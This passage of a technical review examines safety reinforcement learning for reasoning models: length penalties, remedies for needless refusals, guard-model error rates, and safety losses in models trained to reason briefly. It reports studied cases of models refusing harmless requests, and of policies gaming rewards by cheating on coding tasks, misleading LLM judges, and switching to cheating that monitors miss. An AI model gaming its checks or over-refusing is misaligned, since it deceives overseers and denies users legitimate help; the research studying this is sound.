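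The losses on GPQA are larger, at 2.8 points for the guard-only reward and 4.7 for the hybrid. They are only suggestive, because a single pass through the widely used 198-question version has a standard error of 3.5 points. If the losses are real, the hybrid reward, which includes a helpfulness score, harmed scientific reasoning more than the guard-only reward did. The hybrid model's better win rate on Arena-Hard doesn't settle whether its reasoning got worse, since GPT-4.1 judged that test and may favour the same kind of answer as the helpfulness scorer. Without a chain of thought, the hybrid model lost only 0.9 points on GPQA.

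Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026) found larger losses in *DeShortcut-Align*, where they trained three reasoning models for safety in several ways. The table gives each model's average score on four tests of mathematics, general knowledge and programming. "Supervised" means training the model to imitate safe responses, and the last column shows the paper's own method, described below.

| Model | Untrained | Supervised | GRPO | Their method with GRPO |
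|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 67.7 | 62.1 | 63.9 | 65.8 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 74.8 | 67.5 | 73.9 | 76.6 |
| Qwen3-4B | 81.8 | 75.9 | 77.7 | 78.5 |

Plain GRPO lowered overall scores by 0.9 to 4.0 points, and supervised training lowered them by 5.6 to 7.3. More than half of Qwen3-4B's loss under GRPO came from the general-knowledge test MMLU, where its score fell from 82.5% to 73.7%, while its score on MATH-500 didn't change. A developer who tests only mathematics could therefore miss most of the loss.

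Almost all of the 14B model's improvement over its untrained version comes from MMLU. Its published MMLU score, 74.40%, needs caution because Qwen3-4B has exactly the same score under the same method. The match may be a coincidence or a copying error.

Wang, Wang and colleagues also found that much of the drop in reasoning scores came from imitation, the stage in which their models copied examples of safe reasoning before reinforcement learning. Across three sizes of Qwen3, the average on five reasoning tests fell by 1.6 to 2.0 points during imitation. Reinforcement learning with their own variant of GRPO then changed the average by no more than half a point in either direction, but with ordinary GRPO the 4B model lost a further 2.1 points.

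The same contrast appears when researchers train for capability and then measure safety. In *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff*, Cho, Song and colleagues compared models before and after training on mathematics or code. Reinforcement learning on checkable answers lowered the rate of harmful responses by about 3 percentage points, while supervised training on worked solutions raised it by 25. The supervised comparison covers only two models, which other groups trained on their own data, so differences in the data may explain part of the gap.

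Cho and colleagues also derive a formula that helps to show what a length penalty might change. It uses the same best policy as the earlier calculation of refusal rates, where τ sets the strength of the pull towards the starting model. If *s* is any property of a response and *r* is its reward, training changes the average of *s* on a given prompt by

$$\frac{\text{Cov}\big(s,\, e^{\,r/\tau}\big)}{\text{E}\big[e^{\,r/\tau}\big]}$$

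with both terms calculated over the starting model's responses. Cho and colleagues take *s* to be safety and *r* to be correctness, but the algebra works equally well the other way round. On a maths problem, every response is safe, so a safety reward is constant, the covariance is zero and accuracy on that problem doesn't change. A length penalty does vary between responses. On problems where longer attempts are more often right, the covariance is negative and accuracy falls. The formula covers only prompts in the training set, so it can't explain why training on harmful prompts alone lowered GPQA or MMLU scores.

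### Mixing harmless prompts into the training

Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, tested TARS, their more direct way to prevent needless refusals. They started with Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a 1.5-billion-parameter model with no training in long reasoning. They first trained it to imitate about 3,600 DeepSeek-R1 responses to harmful prompts. They then trained it with GRPO on a mix of 2,000 harmful and harmless prompts, with eight rollouts per prompt.

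The reward depends on whether the prompt is harmful. On a harmful prompt, OpenAI's Moderation API gives the final answer a harm score between 0 and 1 in each of several categories. If the highest score is *m*, the reward is 1 when *m* is below 0.1 and 1 − *m* otherwise. On a harmless prompt, a general preference model called GRM rates how well the answer does the task, and a sigmoid function maps that rating to a value between 0 and 1. A response without a properly marked chain of thought gets 0 in either case.

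Kim and colleagues arrived at this design after early runs failed. Those runs used only harmful prompts and the safety reward. The reward soon reached its ceiling, and responses became much shorter even without a length penalty. The resulting model also refused harmless requests. When a user asked how to shoot a goal in football, it reasoned briefly that instructions might help someone injure another player, and declined. In another run, some examples for the imitation stage had empty chains of thought, and the model learned to refuse without reasoning.

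Kim and colleagues conclude that the model settles on the shortest reasoning it saw during imitation, but they don't establish why. One possible contributor is GRPO's original formula, which divides each rollout's update by the rollout's length. If a 100-token refusal and a 1,000-token answer have the same positive advantage, each token of the refusal gets ten times the weight. Whatever the cause, their result is the best evidence so far that a safety score can shorten reasoning by itself.

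Adding harmless prompts prevented the failure. Kim and colleagues varied the share of harmful prompts from 10% to 90%. As that share rose, the models resisted more attacks, but they also refused more harmless requests and reasoned less. Half of the harmless prompts were requests from the OR-Bench dataset that sound dangerous but aren't. Including them reduced needless refusals without making the models less safe.

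Scoring helpfulness on the harmful prompts, instead of adding harmless ones, gave a similar trade-off between safety and refusals. Kim and colleagues preferred mixing harmful and harmless prompts because this offered a wider range of balances. Both approaches did well on tests that didn't use the training scorers. In these tests, a classifier decided whether attacks had succeeded, and an evaluator counted refusals on XSTest, a set of harmless questions with alarming wording.

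The model with an even mix also varied the length of its reasoning with the prompt. On a test of harmful and borderline requests, it used an average of 290 tokens of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice that needs a qualified professional. It scored slightly higher than the starting model on GPQA and MATH-500 and slightly lower on another knowledge test, MMLU-Pro. Because the starting model had little reasoning ability to lose, these scores are weak evidence of how much the training would harm a strong reasoning model.

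### Two designs that pay for compliance

Wang, Wang and colleagues give the model a tool for searching a list of 107 safety rules when a request looks doubtful. Qwen3Guard supplies most of the reward. A safe response to a harmful prompt earns 1.5. On a sensitive prompt, meaning a harmless one that sounds harmful, a safe response earns 0.5 and complying earns another 1.0, so a needless refusal gets a third of the reward for a safe response that complies. The training set had 923 harmful prompts and 2,500 sensitive ones. Badly formed searches reduce the reward, and it falls to zero if the response refers to a rule search that never happened.

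Liu, Sun and colleagues suspected that safety-trained models refuse because of single words such as "exploit". To find these words, they masked each part of a harmful prompt in turn and measured how much the probability of refusal changed. GPT-4o then wrote harmless prompts containing the same words, for instance about defending a system instead of attacking it. During training, GPT-4o also judged the responses, rewarding refusals of harmful prompts and helpful answers to harmless ones. Another training term discouraged the model from relying on the formatting around a user's message.

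The results support the suspicion about single words. After plain GRPO, the 7B model refused 95% of 150 harmless prompts that shared key words with harmful ones. After the full method, it refused 33%. On three standard over-refusal tests, plain GRPO raised the model's average refusal rate from 1.7% to 74.3%. Adding only the harmless prompts to plain GRPO lowered that rate to 28.7%, while the share of harmful prompts the model handled safely fell from 99.9% to 98.4%. The harmless prompts therefore account for most of the drop in over-refusal, but the model still refused far more harmless requests than before safety training.

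Both groups trained Qwen3-4B, which allows a rough comparison. The table shows percentages before and after each group's full training.

| Qwen3-4B | Wang, Wang and colleagues | Liu, Sun and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful prompts handled safely, average | 65.7 → 98.9 | 70.8 → 98.3 |
| XSTest, harmless prompts refused | 3.2 → 7.6 | 8 → 7 |
| OKTest, harmless prompts refused | 5.3 → 9.7 | 10 → 4 |
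| OR-Bench-Hard, harmless prompts refused | 19.8 → 6.0 | not tested |
| FalseReject, harmless prompts refused | not tested | 19 → 45 |

On the two over-refusal tests that both groups used, the trained models scored fairly similarly. The results on the harder tests differ much more, but they don't show that one method is better. Wang, Wang and colleagues took their sensitive training prompts from OR-Bench, so OR-Bench-Hard is close to their training data. On their other four over-refusal tests, the average refusal rate rose from 2.6% to 6.0%. They also used Qwen3Guard for both the training rewards and the test verdicts. Liu, Sun and colleagues used GPT-4o for training and Llama Guard for the safety tests, which is a stronger check. However, they used only 100 prompts from each over-refusal test and counted any answer short of full compliance as a refusal.

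Liu, Sun and colleagues also compared their method with TARS on the 7B model. The model trained with TARS refused fewer harmless prompts (12.3% against 31.0%) but also handled fewer harmful prompts safely (79.0% against 97.1%). TARS might have come closer to their result with a different share of harmful prompts in its training data.

### How a length penalty might weaken these remedies

The experiments tested four remedies for needless refusals: a penalty for refusing, a helpfulness score, harmless prompts in the training set, and a bonus for complying. None of the experiments included a length penalty, so its effect on these remedies can only be inferred.

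The closest observation comes from Wang, Wang and colleagues. Their model consulted the safety rules more often than necessary, so in one run they subtracted 0.1 from the reward (1.5 in full) for each consultation on a sensitive prompt. In fewer than 50 steps, the model stopped consulting the rules on sensitive prompts altogether, instead of learning when it needed them.

This may be another case of the cancellation described earlier, in which even a tiny penalty has its full effect when all responses to a prompt are otherwise equally good. A length penalty could remove reasoning about safety in the same way. The damage here was slight. Compared with ordinary GRPO, average safety fell from 99.1% to 98.7%, needless refusals rose from 4.4% to 5.5%, and the average reasoning score fell by 2 points.

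The Qwen team's refusal penalty would probably outweigh a length penalty when a group contains both refusals and safe answers, because their scores normally differ by at least 5 points and a typical length penalty is at most 0.3. But the caps can also make scores identical. If helpfulness scores normally lie above −5, every refusal gets −5 and every unsafe response gets −10. In a group made up entirely of refusals, or entirely of unsafe responses, only length would then determine the update.

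The replies that the hybrid reward encourages are also long. *UpSafe°C* (2025), a study of another safety method, measured responses to harmless prompts that sound harmful. The median full refusal had 48 characters, the median partial refusal 2,227 and the median full answer 2,787. A length penalty would therefore penalize a partial refusal nearly as much as a full answer, and a full refusal almost not at all. A partial refusal is roughly 550 tokens longer than a full one, which would lower the reward by only 0.04 with α = 0.3 and a maximum length of 4,000 tokens. That is tiny compared with a 5-point refusal penalty, but it could matter if the refusal penalty were weaker or the helpfulness scorer barely distinguished partial refusals from full ones.

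TARS looks more vulnerable because it depends on harmless prompts to keep the model reasoning. On harmful prompts, every response with harm scores below 0.1 earns a reward of 1, so groups in which all responses earn the same reward should soon become common. A length penalty would then directly shorten the reasoning on those prompts. If the penalty also applied to harmless prompts, it would weaken the pressure that keeps reasoning long. The helpfulness score would still favour answering over refusing, so the model would more likely keep answering but stop thinking carefully about borderline cases. Applying the penalty only to harmless prompts, much as SafeWork-R1 did, would avoid the direct pressure on harmful ones.

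With the compliance bonus, an answer to a sensitive prompt gets 1.0 more reward than a refusal. A linear length penalty with α = 0.3 can't make the refusal score higher, and L1's steeper penalty could do so only if the answer were thousands of tokens longer. Thin answers are a more plausible problem, because Qwen3Guard judges whether a response complies but not how good it is. Once every response in a group complies, the length penalty favours the shortest.

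A length penalty could also do harm late in training. In the plain GRPO run that Liu, Sun and colleagues tracked, the reward levelled off near its maximum after about 100 steps and the updates became very small. By then the model was already refusing many harmless prompts. With a length penalty, training would have kept updating the model to shorten its responses.

Both this team and the Qwen team discarded prompts with uniform results before training, but that wouldn't prevent this problem. The filter uses the untrained model's responses, and many of the remaining prompts start to produce uniform groups once training succeeds. A developer would have to repeat the check on every group throughout training.

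## How often safety judges err, and what training does with the errors

Most of the calculations so far have assumed that the judge is right. In *Shorter, but Still Trustworthy?*, Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2026) used Llama Guard 3 to label models' answers to HarmBench, a benchmark of 400 harmful requests. They checked how often it was right by comparing 513 of its verdicts with human labels.

| | Human label: unsafe | Human label: safe |
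|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3: unsafe | 175 | 30 |
| Llama Guard 3: safe | 20 | 288 |

Llama Guard 3 agreed with the human labels on 463 of the 513 answers, or 90%. It passed 20 of the 195 unsafe answers (10.3%) and flagged 30 of the 318 safe ones (9.4%). With samples of this size, the true miss rate could plausibly be from 6% to 15%, and the true false-alarm rate from 6% to 13%.

### Most late penalties fall on safe answers

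The two error rates are nearly equal, but as training makes the policy safer, false alarms come to outnumber correct flags because fewer answers are unsafe. If a policy gives 1,000 answers and 97% are truly safe, 30 are unsafe and 970 are safe. At the audit's error rates, the judge flags 27 of the unsafe answers and about 91 of the safe ones, so only 23% of the flagged answers are unsafe.

| Share of answers that are truly safe | Share of flagged answers that are truly unsafe |
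|---|---|
| 62% (the audited sample) | 85% |
| 80% | 70% |
| 90% | 51% |
| 95% | 33% |
| 97% | 23% |
| 99% | 9% |

GRPO penalizes a wrongly flagged answer as heavily as a correctly flagged one. When only one answer in a group of 16 is flagged, its advantage is −3.75, the lowest possible for a group of that size.

False alarms also favour refusals if they fall mainly on helpful answers. Suppose the judge flags 9.4% of safe, helpful answers and never flags a refusal. A refusal then earns 0.094 more on average than one of these answers. Under a linear length penalty with α = 0.3 and a maximum length of 4,000 tokens, a response would have to be about 1,260 tokens shorter to gain that much. The judge's mistakes could therefore push the policy towards refusing about as strongly as the length penalty does. The size of this effect is uncertain because Zeng and colleagues don't report how many of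 the 318 safe answers were refusals. If half were, and the judge flagged none of them, its false-alarm rate on the other safe answers would be 19%. The rate is probably lower on harmless requests.

Random false alarms counteract the length penalty in one way, by breaking up uniform groups. If a policy answers safely 97% of the time and the judge is perfect, 61% of groups of 16 answers are uniform. If the errors found in the audit fell independently on each answer, only 13% would be. The real figure is probably in between, because answers to the same prompt resemble one another and a judge is likely to make the same mistake on several of them.

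All these figures are based on fixed error rates, but the rates may well change as the policy does. A policy that refuses more often produces text that is easier to judge, so false alarms should become rarer. Misses may become more common, because training reinforces any unsafe answer that the judge passes. Hu, Ward and colleagues (2026) warn in *Reducing Reward Hacking by Localizing Bad Behavior Instead of Penalizing It* that a monitor useful early in training may later stop detecting reward hacking.

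### Accuracy on other kinds of text

The audit may also overstate Llama Guard 3's accuracy, because the model does unusually well on HarmBench. The audit's counts give an F1 score of 87.5. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* gives the model a similar score on HarmBench responses, 84.5, but only 67.9 and 45.2 on two other sets of labelled responses, BeaverTails and SafeRLHF. F1 scores from different datasets aren't strictly comparable, because they depend on how many texts are unsafe and on who labelled them, but a developer still shouldn't expect the audit's error rates to hold on other prompts.

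Accuracy also varies by language. The table gives F1 scores on a multilingual set of responses, with Qwen3Guard in its strict setting, which counts responses labeled "controversial" as unsafe.

| Guard model | English | Chinese | Arabic | Korean | Eight other languages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 69.7 | 62.8 | 62.6 | 64.0 | 65.4 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 66.4 | 56.0 | 46.8 | 51.9 | 52.2 |
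| WildGuard | 74.5 | 70.8 | 44.4 | 65.2 | 58.8 |
| Qwen3Guard-4B | 79.3 | 76.1 | 78.6 | 76.0 | 77.5 |

WildGuard's score is 30 points lower in Arabic than in English, while Qwen3Guard's is nearly the same in both. A safety reward based on a guard like WildGuard would be much less reliable in some languages than in others.

Some guard models find chains of thought harder to judge than ordinary responses, but not all do. The Qwen team's test of reasoning text uses BeaverTails prompts, so its scores can be roughly compared with scores on ordinary BeaverTails responses. WildGuard scores 13 points lower on the reasoning text, and Llama Guard 4 scores 9 points lower. Qwen3Guard-4B drops by less than 3 points, and Llama Guard 3 scores 4 points higher.

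On borderline content, whether a verdict counts as an error depends on the policy behind the labels. To find such content, the Qwen team trained a strict and a lenient guard model and marked the texts on which they disagreed as controversial. On a set of user requests from OpenAI, Qwen3Guard-4B scores 80.7 if controversial requests count as safe and 68.3 if they count as unsafe. On another set, Aegis, it scores 76.3 if they count as safe and 90.8 if they count as unsafe. The choice matters less for responses, which safety rewards usually score, and changes results on the English response tests by at most about 5 points.

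Guard models can still give very different verdicts on responses about particular subjects. On a Chinese test of politically sensitive topics, Qwen3Guard-4B scored 90.3, Llama Guard 3 scored 28.0 and WildGuard scored 17.7. Half the responses in this test are labelled harmful, so if at least half of Llama Guard 3's flags were correct, it caught fewer than a fifth of the harmful responses. The Qwen team built the test, and the team's safety policy has a category for such topics, so the gap probably reflects different definitions of harm as well as differences in skill, and a developer who chooses a guard model also adopts its definition.

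### Two judges of the same model

Such disagreements can change the apparent result of safety training, as they did for the Qwen team's versions of Qwen3-4B. The table compares the earlier WildGuard safety ratings for thinking mode with those from the team's second judge, a general-purpose Qwen3 model with 235 billion parameters.

| Judge | Untrained | Hybrid reward | Guard-only reward |
|---|---|---|---|
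| WildGuard | 59.0% | 97.4% | 100.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 43.8% | 83.4% | 99.7% |

Training with the hybrid reward eliminated 94% of unsafe responses according to WildGuard, but about 70% according to Qwen3-235B. The two judges must have disagreed on at least 14% of the hybrid model's responses, or roughly 310 of 2,210.

The two judges agree almost completely about the guard-only model, probably because most of its responses are refusals, which are easy to judge. The hybrid model's replies more often discuss a harmful request without quite fulfilling it. Qwen3-235B was already the stricter judge by 15 points before training, which suggests that much of the later gap comes from its stricter standard. The scores don't show which judge is more accurate. People would have to label the disputed responses to find out.

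### Random errors and errors a policy can learn

How much harm a judge's errors do depends on whether the policy can learn to cause them. If the errors are purely random, safe answers still earn 0.80 more on average than unsafe ones at the audit's error rates, and a linear length penalty with α = 0.3 can't outweigh that difference. This protection disappears for any type of harm that the judge almost never catches.

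Random error can still do damage. In experiments on a programming task, Qwen3-4B could earn the reward by cheating instead of solving the problem, and without any safeguard it ended up cheating 79% of the time. A penalty based on a perfect monitor reduced this to almost zero. When the researchers reversed 10% of the monitor's verdicts at random, the model still learned to cheat in one of three runs, and the cheating rate averaged 15% across the three.

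This could happen because a cheat that the monitor missed earned 3.5, while a detected cheat and an honest failure each earned 0.5. With the monitor missing one cheat in ten, cheating earned 0.8 on average, more than failing honestly. Safety training is less exposed to this problem because a model that can't answer a request safely can always refuse it, and judges nearly always pass refusals.

A monitor's overall accuracy was a poor guide to how well it prevented cheating. A language-model judge was right only about half the time during training, but it caught 85% to 95% of the cheating, and penalties based on it still gave some protection. However, many penalties fell on honest solutions, so the model learned less programming. Discarding the flagged responses instead of penalising them worked less well, and the model learned to cheat in two of three runs. In the runs where cheating took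 hold, the monitors' accuracy fell by about 16 points over training, but there were too few such runs to establish that the model had learned to evade the monitors.

*When the Judge Gets Played* (Su, 2026) describes a clearer case of a policy learning to exploit a judge's errors. GPT-4o judged Qwen3-4B's answers to factual questions by comparing them with reference answers. On questions the model had not trained on, the share of answers that GPT-4o marked correct rose from 5.3% to 31.3%, while the share that actually contained the reference answer went from 8.0% to 6.7%.

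Su had GPT-4o grade the same answers five times, and at least 95% of them got the same grade every time, so averaging several of its verdicts wouldn't have fixed the problem. Nothing similar happened in the study's other 15 training runs, and the problem didn't recur after Su simplified the judge's instructions. So models don't always learn to exploit a judge's weak spots in training. But a safety judge has no reference answer to compare with, so it may be more prone to error.

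A penalty can also replace one kind of cheating with another. In *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B on arithmetic puzzles that it could cheat on in three ways. Their monitor always detected one of these and never detected the other two. With a penalty for detected cheating, the detectable kind disappeared, but the model cheated in an undetected way on about 26% of attempts. The size of the penalty made little difference. A developer relying on the same monitor would have seen no cheating. Ward and colleagues deliberately chose tasks and monitors for which penalties fail, so the 26% doesn't indicate how often this happens in practice.

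### Better judges do not always help

A judge's accuracy on a fixed test doesn't reliably predict how it will perform in training, so a more accurate judge may not help. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) used ratings from a strong open model, gpt-oss-120b, as a substitute for the truth. The model rated the general quality of about 164,000 responses from 0 to 9, and smaller Qwen3 models learned to reproduce its ratings. Some of these judges gave a score immediately, and others reasoned first. The researchers then used GRPO to train policies on each judge's scores and had gpt-oss-120b rate the policies' responses.

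Most policies trained with judges that didn't reason learned to get the maximum score from those judges, but their ratings from gpt-oss-120b eventually fell. Larger judges delayed the fall but didn't prevent it, and a penalty for drifting away from the starting model didn't prevent it either.

With judges that reasoned, both sets of scores rose, but when the researchers read more than 100 of one policy's outputs, they found that it had learned to mislead both judges. Its outputs also misled GPT-4.1, the judge for a public creative writing benchmark, which preferred them to those of Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash about 90% of the time.

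The table compares how closely three judges agreed with gpt-oss-120b before policy training (100 would be perfect agreement) with what happened afterwards.

| Judge | Agreement before training | Policies' final ratings from gpt-oss-120b |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning, given written criteria | 89.7 | Fell |
| 4B, reasoning learned from gpt-oss-120b | 85.9 | Rose, by misleading it |
| 4B, reasoning learned without its examples | 85.1 | Fell |

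Training on the scores of the judge that agreed most with gpt-oss-120b did not lead to the highest ratings, and the two small reasoning judges led to opposite results even though they agreed with gpt-oss-120b almost equally. These judges rated general quality, not safety, and the policies wrote no chain of thought. But the results are a reason to test a safety judge both on a fixed set of labelled answers and by training a model on its scores.

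### What a held-out judge can and cannot reveal

A held-out judge, which tests the model but has no part in training it, can expose errors that only the training judge makes. The warning sign is a gap between the two judges' scores that widens during training, as it did with the judges that didn't reason. A steady gap may mean only that one judge is stricter. New questions alone are not enough to expose these errors. Su's test used new questions with the same judge, and the false improvement still appeared.

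A held-out judge can't expose an error it shares with the training judge. If two judges each miss 10% of unsafe answers, only 1% get past both judges when their errors are independent, but 10% do when they miss the same answers.

Zeng and colleagues compared Llama Guard 3 with a second judge, deepseek-v4-flash, on the same 513 answers and found 91% agreement. We can't tell from their published counts whether the second judge catches the unsafe answers that Llama Guard 3 misses. Of the 308 answers that Llama Guard 3 passed, 20 were unsafe according to human labels and 18 according to the second judge. These two sets could overlap almost completely or not at all, so both judges may have missed anywhere from 2 to all 20 of the answers that humans labeled unsafe.

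Using several judges from different developers can reduce the risk. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) evaluates its policies with a panel of three frontier models from different families. A panel guards against the peculiarities of any one model but not against mistakes that all its members make. The policy that Liu, Yu and colleagues examined misled two OpenAI models and a judge built on Alibaba's Qwen3, although the Qwen3 judge had learned its reasoning from one of the OpenAI models.

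Human labeling is the most direct check for shared errors, but it becomes expensive as the policy improves. If 97% of answers are safe and the judge misses 10.3% of the unsafe ones, people would have to label about 6,500 randomly chosen answers to find 20 that the judge missed.

Even a perfect held-out judge would pass needless refusals, so a developer also needs tests with harmless prompts.

### Keeping the judge's verdict out of the reward

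Ward and colleagues propose a way to use a flawed monitor without rewarding the policy for evading it. Their method, GRAFT (Gradient Routing Adapter Fine-Tuning), freezes the original model's parameters and adds two sets of new ones to every layer. A response that the monitor doesn't flag updates both sets. A flagged response updates only one of them, at double strength, and the developer removes that set after training. A flag doesn't lower the reward for a response, so the policy gains nothing by avoiding flags. The developer also trains the remaining set on its own, usually on a similar task that offers no way to cheat, so that it works without the other set.

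On the arithmetic puzzles, the full model cheated in the detectable way on up to 38% of attempts. Removing the second set reduced cheating of every kind to nearly zero. On a version where cheating was impossible, the remaining model's solve rate was also about 16 percentage points higher than the starting model's. Ward and colleagues suggest that a policy already earning the full reward from one form of cheating has little to gain from discovering others.

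In a related experiment without reinforcement learning, Qwen3-32B learned to program from examples, half of which involved cheating. The labels identified only a fifth of the cheating examples, but the resulting model didn't cheat on any of 99 test tasks, even when instructed to. This result comes from a single training run.

GRAFT often taught the intended task less well than a penalty did, and it can fail if what the removable parameters learn from detected cheating doesn't carry over to undetected cheating. Ward and colleagues didn't test language-model judges in their reinforcement learning experiments.

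GRAFT doesn't directly suit a reward that combines a safety score with a length penalty, because removing the safety score would leave only the length penalty. A developer would need to add another reward, such as a helpfulness score, and could then use the guard model's flags to decide which parameters to update. False alarms would probably do less harm this way than by penalizing flagged answers, because the remaining parameters wouldn't be updated on a wrongly flagged safe answer instead of being pushed away from it.

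### Whether length itself changes the verdict

A judge may object more often to longer text, but none of the guard-model tests above measures this. Zeng and colleagues don't break down the audit's errors by length. The Qwen team's reasoning texts differ from ordinary responses in style as well as length, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of length.

The nearest measurement comes from the programming experiments, where the language-model judge was less accurate on longer responses. In one run, responses grew unusually long and the judge missed more cheating. A length penalty might have helped there by making long responses less rewarding. But that judge was checking code for cheating, and a safety judge may behave differently.

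If false alarms become more common with length, they could affect the reward more than the length penalty does. Suppose a judge has the same small chance of wrongly flagging each 100 tokens of a response, and flags 9.4% of safe 700-token responses. It would then flag about 3% of safe 200-token responses and 35% of safe 3,000-token responses. The safety score would be 0.32 higher on average for the 200-token responses, while a length penalty with α = 0.3 and a 4,000-token maximum would add only 0.21 to their advantage.

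These numbers are invented, but a developer could measure the real effect with little effort before training. They would take answers that people have already labelled, create shorter and longer versions with the same safe or unsafe content, and count how often the guard model's verdict changes.

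## Safety tests of models trained to reason briefly

A length penalty might make a model less safe even when it is trained without a safety judge. To test this, Zeng and colleagues compared six reasoning models with 21 versions of them trained to reason briefly. Each model answered every harmful request in HarmBench once, and Llama Guard 3 labelled the answers.

### A ten-point loss on one model

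L1 training rewards correct maths answers of a requested length and has no safety term. It cut Qwen3-8B's share of safe answers from 68.8% to 58.8%, and the L1-Max variant scored 58.0%. With 400 requests, a ten-point loss is about three standard errors, so chance is unlikely to explain it. Mistakes by the judge, Llama Guard 3, are also unlikely to explain it. If the judge erred on both models at the rates found in the human audit, the true loss would be about 12.5 points, because errors in both directions shrink the measured difference.

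On AgentHarm, the same model's completion rate for harmful tasks rose from 55.5% to 61.7%. This is weaker evidence, because the test has only 44 distinct tasks, each in four variants. A model can also complete more harmful tasks because it has become more capable, even if it is no more willing to attempt them.

The table gives HarmBench results for some of the pairs. Each cell shows the original model first, then the shortened version.

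| Original model | How it was shortened | Safe answers | Reasoning tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepScaleR-1.5B | L1 | 21.5% → 20.3% | 655 → 643 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | L1 | 30.5% → 29.0% | 738 → 633 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1 | 68.8% → 58.8% | 682 → 553 |
| Qwen3-8B | L1-Max | 68.8% → 58.0% | 682 → 505 |
| Qwen3-8B | TokenSkip | 68.8% → 65.3% | 682 → 500 |
| Qwen3-8B | "Be concise" prompt | 68.8% → 63.0% | 682 → 880 |
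| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merged by averaging | 71.5% → 75.2% | 1,378 → 224 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merged by task arithmetic | 71.5% → 75.2% | 1,378 → 438 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | Merged by TIES | 71.5% → 64.0% | 1,378 → 439 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | O1-Pruner | 64.2% → 54.2% | 1,718 → 847 |

L1 barely changed the safety of the 1.5B and 7B models, but neither result is strong evidence that shorter reasoning is safe. The 1.5B model's reasoning on HarmBench hardly got shorter, so this comparison is only a weak test of brevity. The 7B model's reasoning shrank by 14%, but the original model gave safe answers only 30.5% of the time, so its safety rate had less room to fall.

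The 1.5B model did get worse on another test, where the honest response is to admit that a passage doesn't contain the answer. L1 cut its reasoning from 1,125 tokens to 395, and the share of honest responses fell from 51.0% to 34.6%. Qwen3-8B's reasoning also got shorter, but its honesty score rose by about 3 points.

### Equally short models that differ in safety

Length alone doesn't explain the safety results. Merging combines the weights of a reasoning model with those of a model that answers more directly. The model merged by averaging used 84% fewer tokens than the original reasoning model and gave safe answers slightly more often. Two other merged models used 438 and 439 tokens, but their safety scores differed by 11 points. Some of this difference may come from how much each merged model kept of the more direct model's tendency to refuse.

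The gap is smaller between two versions of Qwen3-8B at equal length. The version made with TokenSkip, a method that removes less important tokens from the reasoning, was 7 points safer than the version made with L1-Max.

Adding "Be concise" to the system prompt doesn't change a model's weights. On HarmBench, the instruction made the reasoning longer for all three models tested. Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses still fell by about 6 points, but that drop is less than two standard errors. The other two models' scores changed by half a point or less.

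Zeng and colleagues also trained three models to prefer short answers without losing as much safety. They used direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of responses, making the preferred one more likely than the other. They selected pairs from two public datasets in which people or models had preferred the shorter response. The results varied:

| Model trained with DPO | Safe answers on HarmBench | Reasoning tokens on HarmBench |
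|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 30.5% → 34.8% | 738 → 567 |
| Qwen3-8B | 68.8% → 65.0% | 682 → 648 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528-Qwen3-8B | 71.5% → 82.2% | 1,378 → 376 |

Zeng and colleagues emphasise Qwen3-8B, which lost 3.8 points of safety with DPO and 10 with L1. But DPO shortened the model's reasoning on HarmBench by only 5%, against 19% for L1, so the comparison favours DPO. The 19.3% reduction they report for DPO comes from maths tests, and on the harder AIME problems the reasoning grew longer. The third model is a better counterexample, since its reasoning shrank by 73% while its safety score rose by almost 11 points. The experiment doesn't show whether the training method or the choice of preference pairs made the difference. None of these tests included harmless requests that sound harmful, so some of the gain could come from over-refusal.

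### Overwritten refusals or lost deliberation

Zeng and colleagues suggest two mechanisms for the losses. Training a model to shorten its reasoning may overwrite some of the weights that make it refuse. Shortening the chain of thought may also remove the model's chance to notice harm and change course.

If the first mechanism is responsible, the maths training may have reduced safety and the length term may be incidental. *Self-Jailbreaking* (2025) describes how models reason their way out of refusing after harmless training on maths or code, and this can happen even when the reasoning isn't short. However, Cho and colleagues found that reinforcement learning on checkable answers slightly reduced harmful responses. L1 also uses reinforcement learning on checkable answers, so ordinary maths training might not have made Qwen3-8B less safe.

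The missing control is a copy of Qwen3-8B given the same maths training without the length term. This control also matters for measuring brevity, because maths training alone can shorten reasoning. In *Training Language Models to Reason Efficiently*, a 1.5B model used 5,310 tokens per problem on MATH-500 before training, 3,469 after training without a length penalty and 1,716 after training with the strongest penalty. Training without the penalty therefore produced about half of the total saving for this model, and 30% for the 7B model.

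The second mechanism requires the chain of thought to affect whether the model refuses. *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?* (Ri, Panigrahi and Arora, 2026) found that it usually has little effect. Ri, Panigrahi and Arora trained a simple classifier on four reasoning models' internal state at the first token of thinking, before any visible reasoning. The classifier predicted whether the final answer would be a refusal with a balanced accuracy of 76% to 88%, where guessing would score 50%.

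Ri and colleagues then cut chains of thought short at different points and sampled several final answers from each. After the first fifth of the thinking, the answers already agreed about as closely as if 95% of them reflected the same choice. The text often appeared to switch from one choice to another, but about three-quarters of these switches came when the outcome was already nearly certain.

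Turning thinking on changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts. It made Qwen3-8B and two of the other models comply more often with both harmful and harmless requests. L1 lowered Qwen3-8B's share of safe responses by ten percentage points, but it should have made the model refuse more if thinking less had the same effect as not thinking. This is evidence against reduced deliberation being the main cause of the drop, though cutting reasoning by a fifth may affect a model differently from removing it.

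### Changing the thinking without changing the model

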